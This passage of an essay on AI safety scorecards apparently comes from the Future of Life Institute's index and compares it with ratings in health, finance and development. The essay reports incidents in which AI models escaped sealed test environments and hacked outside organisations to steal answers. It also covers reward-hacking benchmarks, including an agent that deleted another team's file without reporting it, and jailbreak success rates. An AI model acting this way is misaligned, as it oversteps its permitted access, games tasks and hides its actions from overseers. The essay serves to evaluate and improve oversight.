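The ranking is more of a problem than the grades. A C+ is not very reassuring, but a company that ranks first with a C+ can call itself "the safest AI company", which is a much better advertisement.

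Individual indicators can mislead too. The Index gives companies credit for outside testing, and readers will probably assume that the testers are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members carry out such evaluations. He argues that the rules overlook a tester's recent job at the developer or a pending job offer from it. They also can't stop a tester from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations captured, but this evidence shows only that a conflict of interest could go unnoticed, not that one changed a result. FLI's survey question about ties to testers should reveal a paid contract, but probably not a job offer.

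Removing the grades would not end the false assurance, because companies would still describe their own safety in their own words. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman defends his numbers as much better than nothing. That is a good reason to publish grades, but not to leave out how uncertain they are. A rater could give a range, or write "not enough evidence" where a company has disclosed almost nothing.

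### When the rater has a cause

A company that rejects a grade only because FLI campaigns for binding AI rules hasn't addressed the evidence behind the grade. But FLI also chooses what the grades measure, and its advocacy could influence that choice.

Two of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain concern FLI's own activities. One is whether the company answered FLI's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which FLI organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company can therefore improve its safety grade by helping with FLI's research or joining its campaign.

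Nobody outside the panel knows how much these two indicators count. Suppose that the reviewers weight all ten equally. The difference between failing both indicators and getting an A on both would then be

$$\frac{2}{10} \times 4.0 = 0.8 \text{ points in the domain}, \qquad \frac{0.8}{6} \approx 0.13 \text{ points overall}.$$

A difference of 0.8 points in the domain is enough to turn a C into a B-. An overall difference of 0.13 is less than half a grade step, but several companies are so close to a boundary that it could change their grade.

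Anthropic is one of them. It answered the survey, so suppose that the reviewers gave it an A for that and nothing for the statement. Its B+ for information sharing means a domain score $D$ of at least 3.3, if FLI rounds down as it appears to. Without the two indicators, the score would be

$$\frac{10D - 0 - 4.0}{8} \geq \frac{33 - 4}{8} \approx 3.6.$$

Anthropic's overall score would rise by at least 0.05, from 2.66 to about 2.71, which would raise its grade from a C+ to a B-. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's grade would rise from a C to a C+. FLI's finding that no company scored above a C+ may therefore depend on how the panel treated a signature on FLI's own statement. Only the reviewers know how much weight they gave the signature, and it may well have been almost none.

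The survey alone could also have changed xAI's grade. The company scored 0.65, and the lowest passing grade, a D-, starts at 0.7. Under equal weights, full marks for answering the survey would have added 0.07, enough for a D-.

The survey indicator is easier to defend than the statement. FLI publishes the companies' full answers, so a company that fills in the survey shares information with the public. Still, not answering hurts a company twice, because it loses credit on this indicator and leaves reviewers with less evidence for others.

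Endorsing a ban, by contrast, shares no information. A developer could test its models with great care and still think a ban unwise or impossible to enforce, while a careless developer could endorse one. FLI would lose very little by dropping this indicator, and doing so would remove one of its critics' best arguments.

A third indicator in the same domain covers how companies try to influence safety laws. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for its shifting position on state bills and for its connection to a political fundraising group. Lobbying is more relevant to safety than a signature, because it can change the rules for every developer. But FLI itself campaigns for safety laws, and a reader who opposes them may reasonably want to see the grade without this indicator.

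### Do different raters agree?

If raters who work separately put companies in the same order, they may be measuring something real. Spearman's rank correlation is a common way to compare two orders. It is 1 when they are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. If $n$ companies have no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between company $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

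FLI's latest Index and SaferAI's 2025 study have five companies in common:

| Company | Rank, FLI | Rank, SaferAI | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - (6 \times 2)/(5 \times 24) = 0.9$.

FLI and GuideLight also both graded five companies in the summer of 2026, and they ranked them in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. With five companies the formula becomes $1 - \sum d_i^2/20$, so the squared differences in rank add up to roughly 2.5. Swapping one pair of neighbours gives 2, and swapping two pairs gives 4. Values in between are possible when companies tie.

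Five companies are too few for that correlation to prove much. A standard approximation, itself rough for so small a sample, gives a 95% confidence interval from about -0.05 to 0.99, which includes both no relationship and almost perfect agreement. If two raters ranked the five companies identically except for swapping first and third, their correlation would be only 0.6.

FLI and GuideLight also rely on many of the same public documents, so a misleading document could lead both raters to agree on a wrong grade.

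FLI has also borrowed directly from other raters. SaferAI supplied both the indicators and the evidence for the safety frameworks domain. For the existential safety domain, FLI used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research, and added newer papers and the companies that AI Lab Watch hadn't covered. Some of the agreement between FLI and these two raters therefore comes from shared material.

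SaferAI scored Meta's framework one point above Google DeepMind's, but FLI's panel later gave Google DeepMind's the higher grade. Both companies updated their frameworks between the two ratings, so the reversal may come from those updates or from disagreement between the raters.

The best evidence would be how closely FLI's reviewers agree, but outsiders can't check this while the individual grades are confidential. The White House study did report how often its two scorers agreed. FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers, which would give readers most of the information they need and still let reviewers be candid.

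### When highly graded companies lost control of their models

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Over the next three months, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The reviewers couldn't have known about these cases, so the cases are a useful test of the grades.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes the first one. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced it had detected a cyberattack by an autonomous system. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The models had been taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, although nobody had told them to, and they hacked other companies as well. OpenAI took several days to realise the models had escaped.

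Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* adds that OpenAI's models had been misbehaving on its servers for two months before the attack, and that OpenAI didn't notice for most of that time. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations, starting in April. Meta disclosed a similar attack. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model submitted a malicious update to a real software project, whose owner spotted and rejected it.

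The Index had ranked these three developers first, second and fourth. Neither account mentions a similar incident at any of the five companies below them. Someone could conclude that the Index has its ranking upside down, but the number of incidents that the public hears about depends on more than safety:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{risky tests} \times \text{escape rate} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share disclosed}.$$

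Suppose a developer called Alder runs 10,000 risky tests, and its models escape in one of every 1,000. Alder notices eight of the ten escapes and discloses all eight. Another developer, Birch, runs 1,000 tests, and its models escape in one of every 100. Birch also has ten escapes, but it notices and discloses only one. Alder therefore reports eight times as many incidents, even though Birch's models escape ten times as often per test.

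Model capability and test conditions explain some of the 2026 record. The companies at the top of the Index have some of the most capable models, and in many of these cases they or the institute had switched off the usual safeguards to test how well a model could hack. According to Understanding AI, the public versions would almost certainly have refused to carry out such attacks. A company with weaker models might have no such incidents, however careless it was.

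Anthropic started looking for escapes because of what had happened at OpenAI, and it disclosed what it found. Other companies may have had escapes and never looked for them, or found them and said nothing. The disclosure therefore counts in favour of Anthropic's honesty, but the company failed to notice the first case for about three months, which counts against its monitoring.

The incidents show a serious failure of practice. Two of the best-graded developers couldn't contain models they knew were good at hacking, and were slow to notice. Both had received a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company got. The indicators in that domain cover which dangerous abilities a company tests for and whether outsiders check the tests, but not whether the company can contain the model during a test.

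The closest indicator, on monitoring and control of models inside the company, is one of four in existential safety. Under equal weights, it makes up about 4% of the overall score, while the three indicators on whistleblowing make up 12.5%. That balance is hard to justify after the summer of 2026.

The Index did contain a warning, though. OpenAI and Anthropic each got a D+ in existential safety, and the reviewers wrote that companies were paying too little attention to the risks of using new models internally. The attacks would have been much less surprising to someone who had read the domain grades and comments than to someone who knew only that Anthropic and OpenAI had ranked first and second.

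Investigators' later findings are worse for the grades than the attack itself. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Recent reports by OpenAI and outside researchers showed that the attack was larger and more severe than first reported, and that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolated environments over several months. Independent researchers have since found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. OpenAI didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

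If the researchers are right, FLI's assumption that official reports are truthful was wrong for some of the facts that matter most in rating safety. The investigation also supports the case for audits, because people with access inside OpenAI corrected an account that outside graders would have had to accept.

### How the models themselves behave

Raters can avoid some of these problems by testing models directly. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It has reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, which cover misuse, the strength of safeguards, and how models behave when acting as agents.

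One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. This kind of cheating led OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

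The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Developer's overall grade, Summer 2026 Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | C |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | C |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | F |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | C |

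The tracker's results match the Index's grades for the top companies. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies FLI graded highest. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models mostly did worse than closed ones, which roughly fits the low grades of the companies that make them. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each cheated in more than half of their runs.

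A single company grade can also hide large differences between models. In the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but both belong to a company with a C, so the Index wouldn't help a customer choose between them. Behaviour may also change faster than the grades do. The Center for AI Safety wrote after the July attack that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed particularly prone to cheating, but by November GPT-6.2 Sol had one of the lowest rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. The results come from different tests, so they don't prove that OpenAI fixed the problem. If it did, it did so within a few months, and FLI grades companies only twice a year.

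Direct measurements can give false assurance too. Gray Swan reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, and both sound low. But an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{50} \approx 51\%$$

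for Astra and about 95% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer might notice and block someone who keeps trying. Still, Astra's safeguards are clearly better on this test without being good enough to stop a patient attacker by themselves.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. It collects new attacks through public competitions, which have paid out over $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Private questions and new attacks should make the tests hard to game, but outsiders have to trust that the questions are fair. They also have a reason to ask about Gray Swan's independence, because Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models did very well.

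The tracker mostly covers models that developers have released, so it can't replace a grade for the company. It provides little evidence about whether a developer protects its models from theft, reports its failures, or can contain a system it hasn't released. OpenAI had the best result on cheating four and a half months after its models escaped and attacked Hugging Face. A customer who wants a reliable agent should probably give more weight to the cheating rate, while a government worried about the next escape needs to know what happens inside the company.

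## Do ratings change what organisations do?

Even an accurate grade improves safety only if someone acts on it. Customers might leave a company with a bad grade. Its managers might dislike the publicity, or fear a penalty that officials have tied to the grade. Employees who already wanted a change can also use the grades to show their bosses that a competitor has made it.

Each of these routes should leave different evidence. If customers drive the improvement, organisations with low grades should lose sales, and those whose customers can't leave should improve less. If shame is enough, organisations should improve even without competition or penalties. A penalty should mainly improve the measures that trigger it, starting when it comes into force.

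Customers seem to respond to restaurant hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting the scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning reduced them by another 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second.

It is hard to see from outside how employees use ratings, so researchers have to ask the people involved. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of an index that ranked 26 large technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The researcher read the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had a clear influence. But people may credit an index with changes their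 company would have made anyway.

Rated organisations might have improved anyway, so researchers need a comparison group. Bommasani and colleagues give a good example from facial recognition. In 2017 researchers showed that three companies' systems worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three had narrowed the gaps considerably, but two systems the researchers hadn't tested before had gaps about as large as the original ones. General progress in the technology can't easily explain that difference. However, the comparison covered only five systems, and the researchers hadn't chosen at random which to test first.

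### English hospital stars

England tried a rating with severe penalties. From 2001 to 2005, officials gave each NHS trust (an organisation such as a hospital or ambulance service) zero to three stars a year. The ratings eventually covered about 600 trusts. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that the stars summarised about 50 kinds of target. A few were "key targets", such as reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and the rest formed a "balanced scorecard".

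The chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing their job. Good performance could bring bonuses, more money and less inspection. Bevan and Hood call this combination "targets and terror".

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had tax-funded health services, but they didn't publish star ratings or tie performance to direct rewards and sanctions. In March 2003, reportedly almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. England's waits had fallen sharply since the star ratings began, while waits in the other countries had generally not improved.

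Patients leaving bad hospitals probably don't explain this, because the government designed the system not to rely on money moving between competing hospitals. Setting targets alone wasn't enough. The eight-minute ambulance target had existed since 1996, but some trusts still reached only 40% of emergencies in time in 1999–2000. After it became a key target in the star ratings, even the worst trust reported reaching nearly 70% in time.

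The comparison can't separate the effect of shame over a bad rating from the effect of fear of dismissal, since English managers faced both. The prime minister's office was also monitoring health targets closely, and health policy differed between the four countries in other ways. According to LSE, Bevan had been a director at the Commission for Health Improvement, where he led its work on the star ratings. That gave him some reason to think well of them, though he and Hood also documented how trusts cheated.

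Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and put anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls in that category. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, so some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

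Nobody knows how much of the improvement was false, because nobody systematically checked the data. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially met a 90% standard for the four-hour target, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had got through within four hours. Two years later the official figure was 96%, while 77% of patients reported getting through in that time. The eight-point rise in patients' reports suggests that some of the progress was real, but the official figures were much too flattering.

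A trust could also have three stars and a terrible clinical service, and researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults. According to a summary, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* concluded in 2006 that performance seemed better but that the harm to other services was unknown. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, was more confident that patients had benefited.

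Bevan and Hood report in *Targets, inspections, and transparency* that for the first two years, managers didn't know the exact targets until about a week before publication. The inspectorate then published the targets in response to demands for openness. Bevan and Hood later recommended making the checks less predictable, with random visits and proper data audits, and publishing the details afterwards. AI raters could do the same. For example, if a contract depended on a developer's incident figures, the rater would need to inspect the original records.

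### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles seemed to be the best evidence that publicity alone could improve health. The county introduced letter grades in January 1998. In 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

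Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates about whether to adopt grades, and found that people cited the food-poisoning result in 61% of them. Ho and colleagues had planned a randomised trial of grades in Seattle, but food-poisoning admissions varied so erratically that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. They went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why the effect had been so clear there.

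The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food poisoning with other digestive illnesses that restaurant grades shouldn't affect. Let $\Delta F$ be the change in the logarithm of food-poisoning admissions after grading began, and $\Delta D$ the same change for other digestive illnesses. The effect of grading should then be

$$(\Delta F_{\text{LA}} - \Delta F_{\text{rest}}) - (\Delta D_{\text{LA}} - \Delta D_{\text{rest}}).$$

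This works only if food poisoning would have followed similar trends in both places without grades. The original data covered 1995 to 1999, too short a period to show that the trends differed. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and found that food poisoning in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The outbreak hit Southern California, so admissions there had further to fall than in the rest of the state. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, they found almost the same apparent effect of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

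They also found a mistake in the statistical model. It let food poisoning and other digestive illnesses follow different trends in Los Angeles, but assumed that they followed the same trend elsewhere. Suppose that food-poisoning admissions fell by 30% both in Los Angeles and in the comparison area, while other digestive admissions stayed the same. The formula above would correctly give an effect of zero. But in a simple version of the original model, with one period before grading and one after, the estimated effect is just

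$$\Delta F_{\text{LA}} - \Delta D_{\text{LA}},$$

and the model would credit grading with the entire 30% fall. When Ho and colleagues allowed separate trends in both places and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in an article also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, that food poisoning had still fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the difference was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with only the rest of Southern California. Grades might have made restaurants cleaner in neighbouring counties too, for example through chains that operate in both places, which would make those counties a poor comparison. But to explain the result, those counties would have to have improved about as much as Los Angeles, which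 seems unlikely.

The reanalysis doesn't rule out an effect on illness, because the better methods can't reliably detect even a substantial one, as Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note in a summary of their work. They also didn't re-examine the findings about customers and inspection scores. So restaurants may well have improved on what inspectors measured, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that inspectors in New York differed too much for the grades to be reliable.

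### Three rounds of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has one of the longest records of any AI scorecard. It rates developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that one aim of the index is to encourage developers to share more. The average score rose and then fell, but the method changed each time.

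| Published | Companies | Source of information | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies filed reports | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies filed reports; researchers searched for information on the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 |

In 2024 companies could publish new information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. The eight developers in both of the first two rounds gained an average of 19 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 and OpenAI gaining one. The index measures disclosure, so raising a score by disclosing more isn't gaming it, but some disclosures were easy to make. Several companies, for example, only had to state that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

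The fall in 2025 may have several causes. The raters made many indicators stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The raters also added companies with low scores, such as xAI and Midjourney, which both got 14. Only seven of the 23 companies they contacted agreed to file reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

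Fewer reports can't explain all of the lower scores, though. Meta filed a report and still lost 29 points, while Anthropic didn't file one and lost only five. Mistral lost 37, but it hadn't filed a report, and its rated model had changed from one that anyone could download to one that customers could use only through Mistral's service. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though the indicators still covered all three.

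The best evidence that ratings influence companies comes from within the 2025 round. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the raters sent each company its provisional scores before publication. Companies then corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some of these changes corrected the raters' mistakes, but the raters also credit the index with prompting new disclosures about preventing model theft. Eight of the 13 companies now describe their protections.

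This influence seems to be strongest when disclosure does a company little harm. Companies reveal much less about their training data, and copyright lawsuits give them a good reason to keep that information private. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, which is more than any transparency score is worth to a developer. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle in 2025. The raters suspect these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

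The three highest scores went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to businesses. This fits the idea that customers can push companies to disclose more, since a business may want documentation before it buys a model. But all three companies filed their own reports, so the ranking doesn't show how much their customers mattered.

### Weakening a promise while being graded

A promise to pause development puts a company at a far greater disadvantage than a disclosure does, because competitors can carry on. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. FLI's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and FLI told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the changes.

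The grades gave these companies little reason not to retreat. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, their overall scores rose by about 0.03 on average. Even if the pause pledge had an indicator to itself among the four on safety frameworks, and reviewers weighted those indicators equally, going from full marks to zero would cost a company only

$$\frac{4.0}{4 \times 6} \approx 0.17$$

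points overall, about half a grade step. A pause could cost it customers, staff and its lead over competitors.

Stelling and colleagues found other weakened commitments, such as the limits that xAI dropped from its framework. A company may have a good reason to change a threshold, such as new research showing that the old one was badly chosen. But without a list of changes and a reason for each, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a mistake or weakened a commitment. Vague wording makes this harder. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and in many frameworks the company says only that it "may consider" important steps such as a pause.

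Companies also changed their position on military work while FLI was grading them. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed these policies between 2024 and 2026 and started seeking defence partnerships. Axios concluded from FLI's findings that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

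### What the missing comparison group hides

Grades didn't stop companies from weakening their promises, but they may have delayed or limited these retreats. FLI grades all the leading developers, so there is no similar ungraded company to compare them with.

The same problem makes it hard to credit the grades for improvements. FLI noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. Mistral and the three Chinese developers were also getting bad grades, but none had published a framework. This suggests the law mattered more than the grades, but it isn't conclusive, because several companies had published frameworks before California required them, and the countries differ in many other ways.

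The English ambulance figures are better evidence that consequences matter, because the target stayed the same while the penalties changed. But a third of the trusts altered their recorded response times. A government that ties contracts or fines to an AI developer's grade should expect companies to respond much more strongly than they do to FLI's grades. It should also expect some to alter their records because that is easier than changing their practices.

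Raters could build an experiment into their own work. FLI could give each company detailed private advice on a random half of the indicators, then check a year later whether the company had improved more on those than on the rest. With nine companies and 37 indicators, it would have 333 results to compare instead of nine overall grades. The experiment would test the effect of the advice, not the grade. It could also exaggerate the benefit if a company neglected the other indicators to improve on the ones it had advice about, so FLI would need to check whether performance on those other indicators had declined.

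## How raters are captured

The English ambulance trusts improved their grades by changing their own records. A rated organisation can also influence the rater, usually without a bribe. Every rater needs money to operate, evidence to judge, and the approval of whoever has authority over it. Anyone who supplies one of these gains some influence over the grades. Credit-rating agencies went wrong mainly through money, the US nursing-home star ratings through evidence, and a World Bank ranking of countries through authority.

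### Money: the credit-rating agencies

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the best. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, also graded securities that banks had built from home loans. The bank selling a security chose the agency and paid it. According to *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), the fee was up to $135,000 for a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a collateralised debt obligation, a more complicated product that bundles other debts.

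A bank that didn't get its AAA from one agency could go to another. This "ratings shopping" inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of $k$ agencies has a probability $p$ of mistakenly giving an AAA to a bad security, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that can try them all gets its AAA with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 20% and there are three agencies, that is 49%. If somebody else picked the agency, it would be 20%.

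The subcommittee found emails in which agency staff acknowledged that their ratings wouldn't hold, and others in which they discussed delaying tougher criteria to protect market share. When the agencies did adopt stricter models, they often didn't apply them to securities they had already rated. They eventually downgraded to junk over 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. One subprime lender, Long Beach, had 75 AAA-rated securities from 2006, and all of them became junk.

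The subcommittee called the mass downgrades of July 2007 the most immediate cause of the crisis. According to HousingWire, S&P replied that its downgrades reflected the collapse in credit quality and didn't cause it, and that, like many others, it had failed to foresee the housing slump. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blamed flawed computer models, a lack of resources and weak public oversight, so financial incentives weren't the only problem. But S&P's defence doesn't explain an email that Franken read to the Senate (*Credit Rating Agencies*, 2013), in which a senior S&P official proposed a meeting about adjusting rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

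Al Franken, a Democratic senator, had already tried to end ratings shopping. His amendment passed the Senate by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010, according to Senator Roger Wicker's *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate* (2010). It would have created a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to choose the agency that gave each of these products its first rating. Most of the board's members would have been investors, such as pension fund managers, who lose money when ratings are wrong. Agencies with a good record would have got more work.

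A month later, negotiators from the two houses replaced the plan with a study (*Reg Reform Conferees Favor Credit Rating Agencies By Striking Franken Amendment*, Inside Mortgage Finance, 2010). The final law still required the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study, but only as the SEC "determines is necessary or appropriate" (*Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, US Code, 2020).

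That wording allowed the SEC to do nothing. The study was due in July 2012, but the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) came out in December, with a note that the commissioners had expressed no view on it. At a public discussion in May 2013, an S&P representative warned that government assignment could slow down markets. That July, Franken complained that the SEC still hadn't proposed a meaningful reform. *SEC Still Weighing Changes to Rating Service Pay* (Ivey, 2019) reported that in December 2019 the SEC still hadn't decided whether the payment model needed changing. The agencies had escaped a rule that 64 senators supported, without any senator having to vote against it again.

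As another remedy, the SEC required banks to share the data behind a rating so that agencies the bank hadn't hired could publish their own ratings. By the time of the 2012 study, this had produced one or two ratings. Nobody was paying for them, and as one SEC commissioner pointed out, an agency that criticises a bank's product may hurt its chances of winning the bank's business. *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings* (Ivey, 2025) reports that three industry groups asked the SEC to drop the disclosures in November 2025.

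### Evidence: the nursing-home stars

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health-insurance programmes, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. The homes don't pay for the rating or choose the rater, but for years they supplied much of the evidence.

Each home started with the stars it had earned from state inspectors. It could then gain or lose one star for staffing and another for measures of residents' health, both of which the homes reported themselves. A home with three stars from inspectors could therefore reach five by reporting plenty of nurses and healthy residents.

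The staffing figures covered only the two weeks before the annual inspection. Nursing homes could roughly predict when inspectors would come, so a manager could bring in extra nurses for those two weeks. Managers could also exaggerate the figures, since nobody routinely checked them against the payroll.

The health reform law of 2010 required CMS to collect nursing homes' staffing data from payroll and other auditable records. Homes had to start submitting these in July 2016, and CMS began using them for star ratings in April 2018. Kaiser Health News found that about seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, and the average fall was 12%. Payroll records also covered every day of the year, which revealed how few staff many homes had at weekends. Research published in *Health Affairs* in 2019 showed that staffing rose around inspections and dropped afterwards.

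Exaggeration explains only part of the 12%, because the new system also deducted meal breaks and missed unpaid overtime by salaried nurses. But the system gave CMS data it could act on, so homes could no longer protect their star ratings by keeping bad records. In the summer of 2018, CMS gave roughly 1,400 homes the lowest staffing rating because they had too many days without a registered nurse or hadn't provided data that auditors could verify.

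CMS had closed off one source of false evidence, but the homes still reported many of the health measures themselves. In 2020 researchers compared these reports with hospital bills and found that the homes had disclosed only about 58% of falls that caused a major injury.

Although this may look more like gaming than capture, because CMS was never trying to please the homes, a rater that publishes whatever the organizations it rates send in will serve their interests, even if it doesn't intend to.

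### Authority: the World Bank's Doing Business ranking

From 2003 the World Bank ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business. Its staff sent questionnaires to local lawyers, accountants and other experts, then scored each country on topics such as starting a company and paying taxes. Governments cared a great deal about the results. India's government, for example, set a goal of reaching the top 50.

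Those governments also own the World Bank. In 2017 its leaders needed China's support for a capital increase they were negotiating, while Chinese officials were complaining about their country's rank. The draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th. According to WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank later hired to investigate, aides to the Bank's president and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to find a way to improve China's position. Staff considered adding Hong Kong's results to China's, but instead changed some of the data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by about one point out of 100, which lifted it seven places to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

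WilmerHale also found that staff altered the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia replaced Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Money played a part here too, because the Bank sold governments advice on reforms that could raise their scores, and Saudi Arabia was a customer. Staff told the investigators they had feared retaliation if they objected.

Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, denied acting improperly. The Fund's board reviewed the case in October 2021 and decided that the investigation hadn't conclusively shown that she had. The dispute was about who was responsible, since the Bank's own review had already confirmed that the published figures were wrong.

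Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank suspended the ranking that August. In September 2021 the Bank published WilmerHale's findings and ended the ranking. The ranking had plenty of other critics by then, many of whom thought it rewarded countries for weakening regulation. An outside panel had advised the Bank in 2013 to keep the report but drop the overall ranks. The Bank kept the ranks, and governments lobbied to change them.

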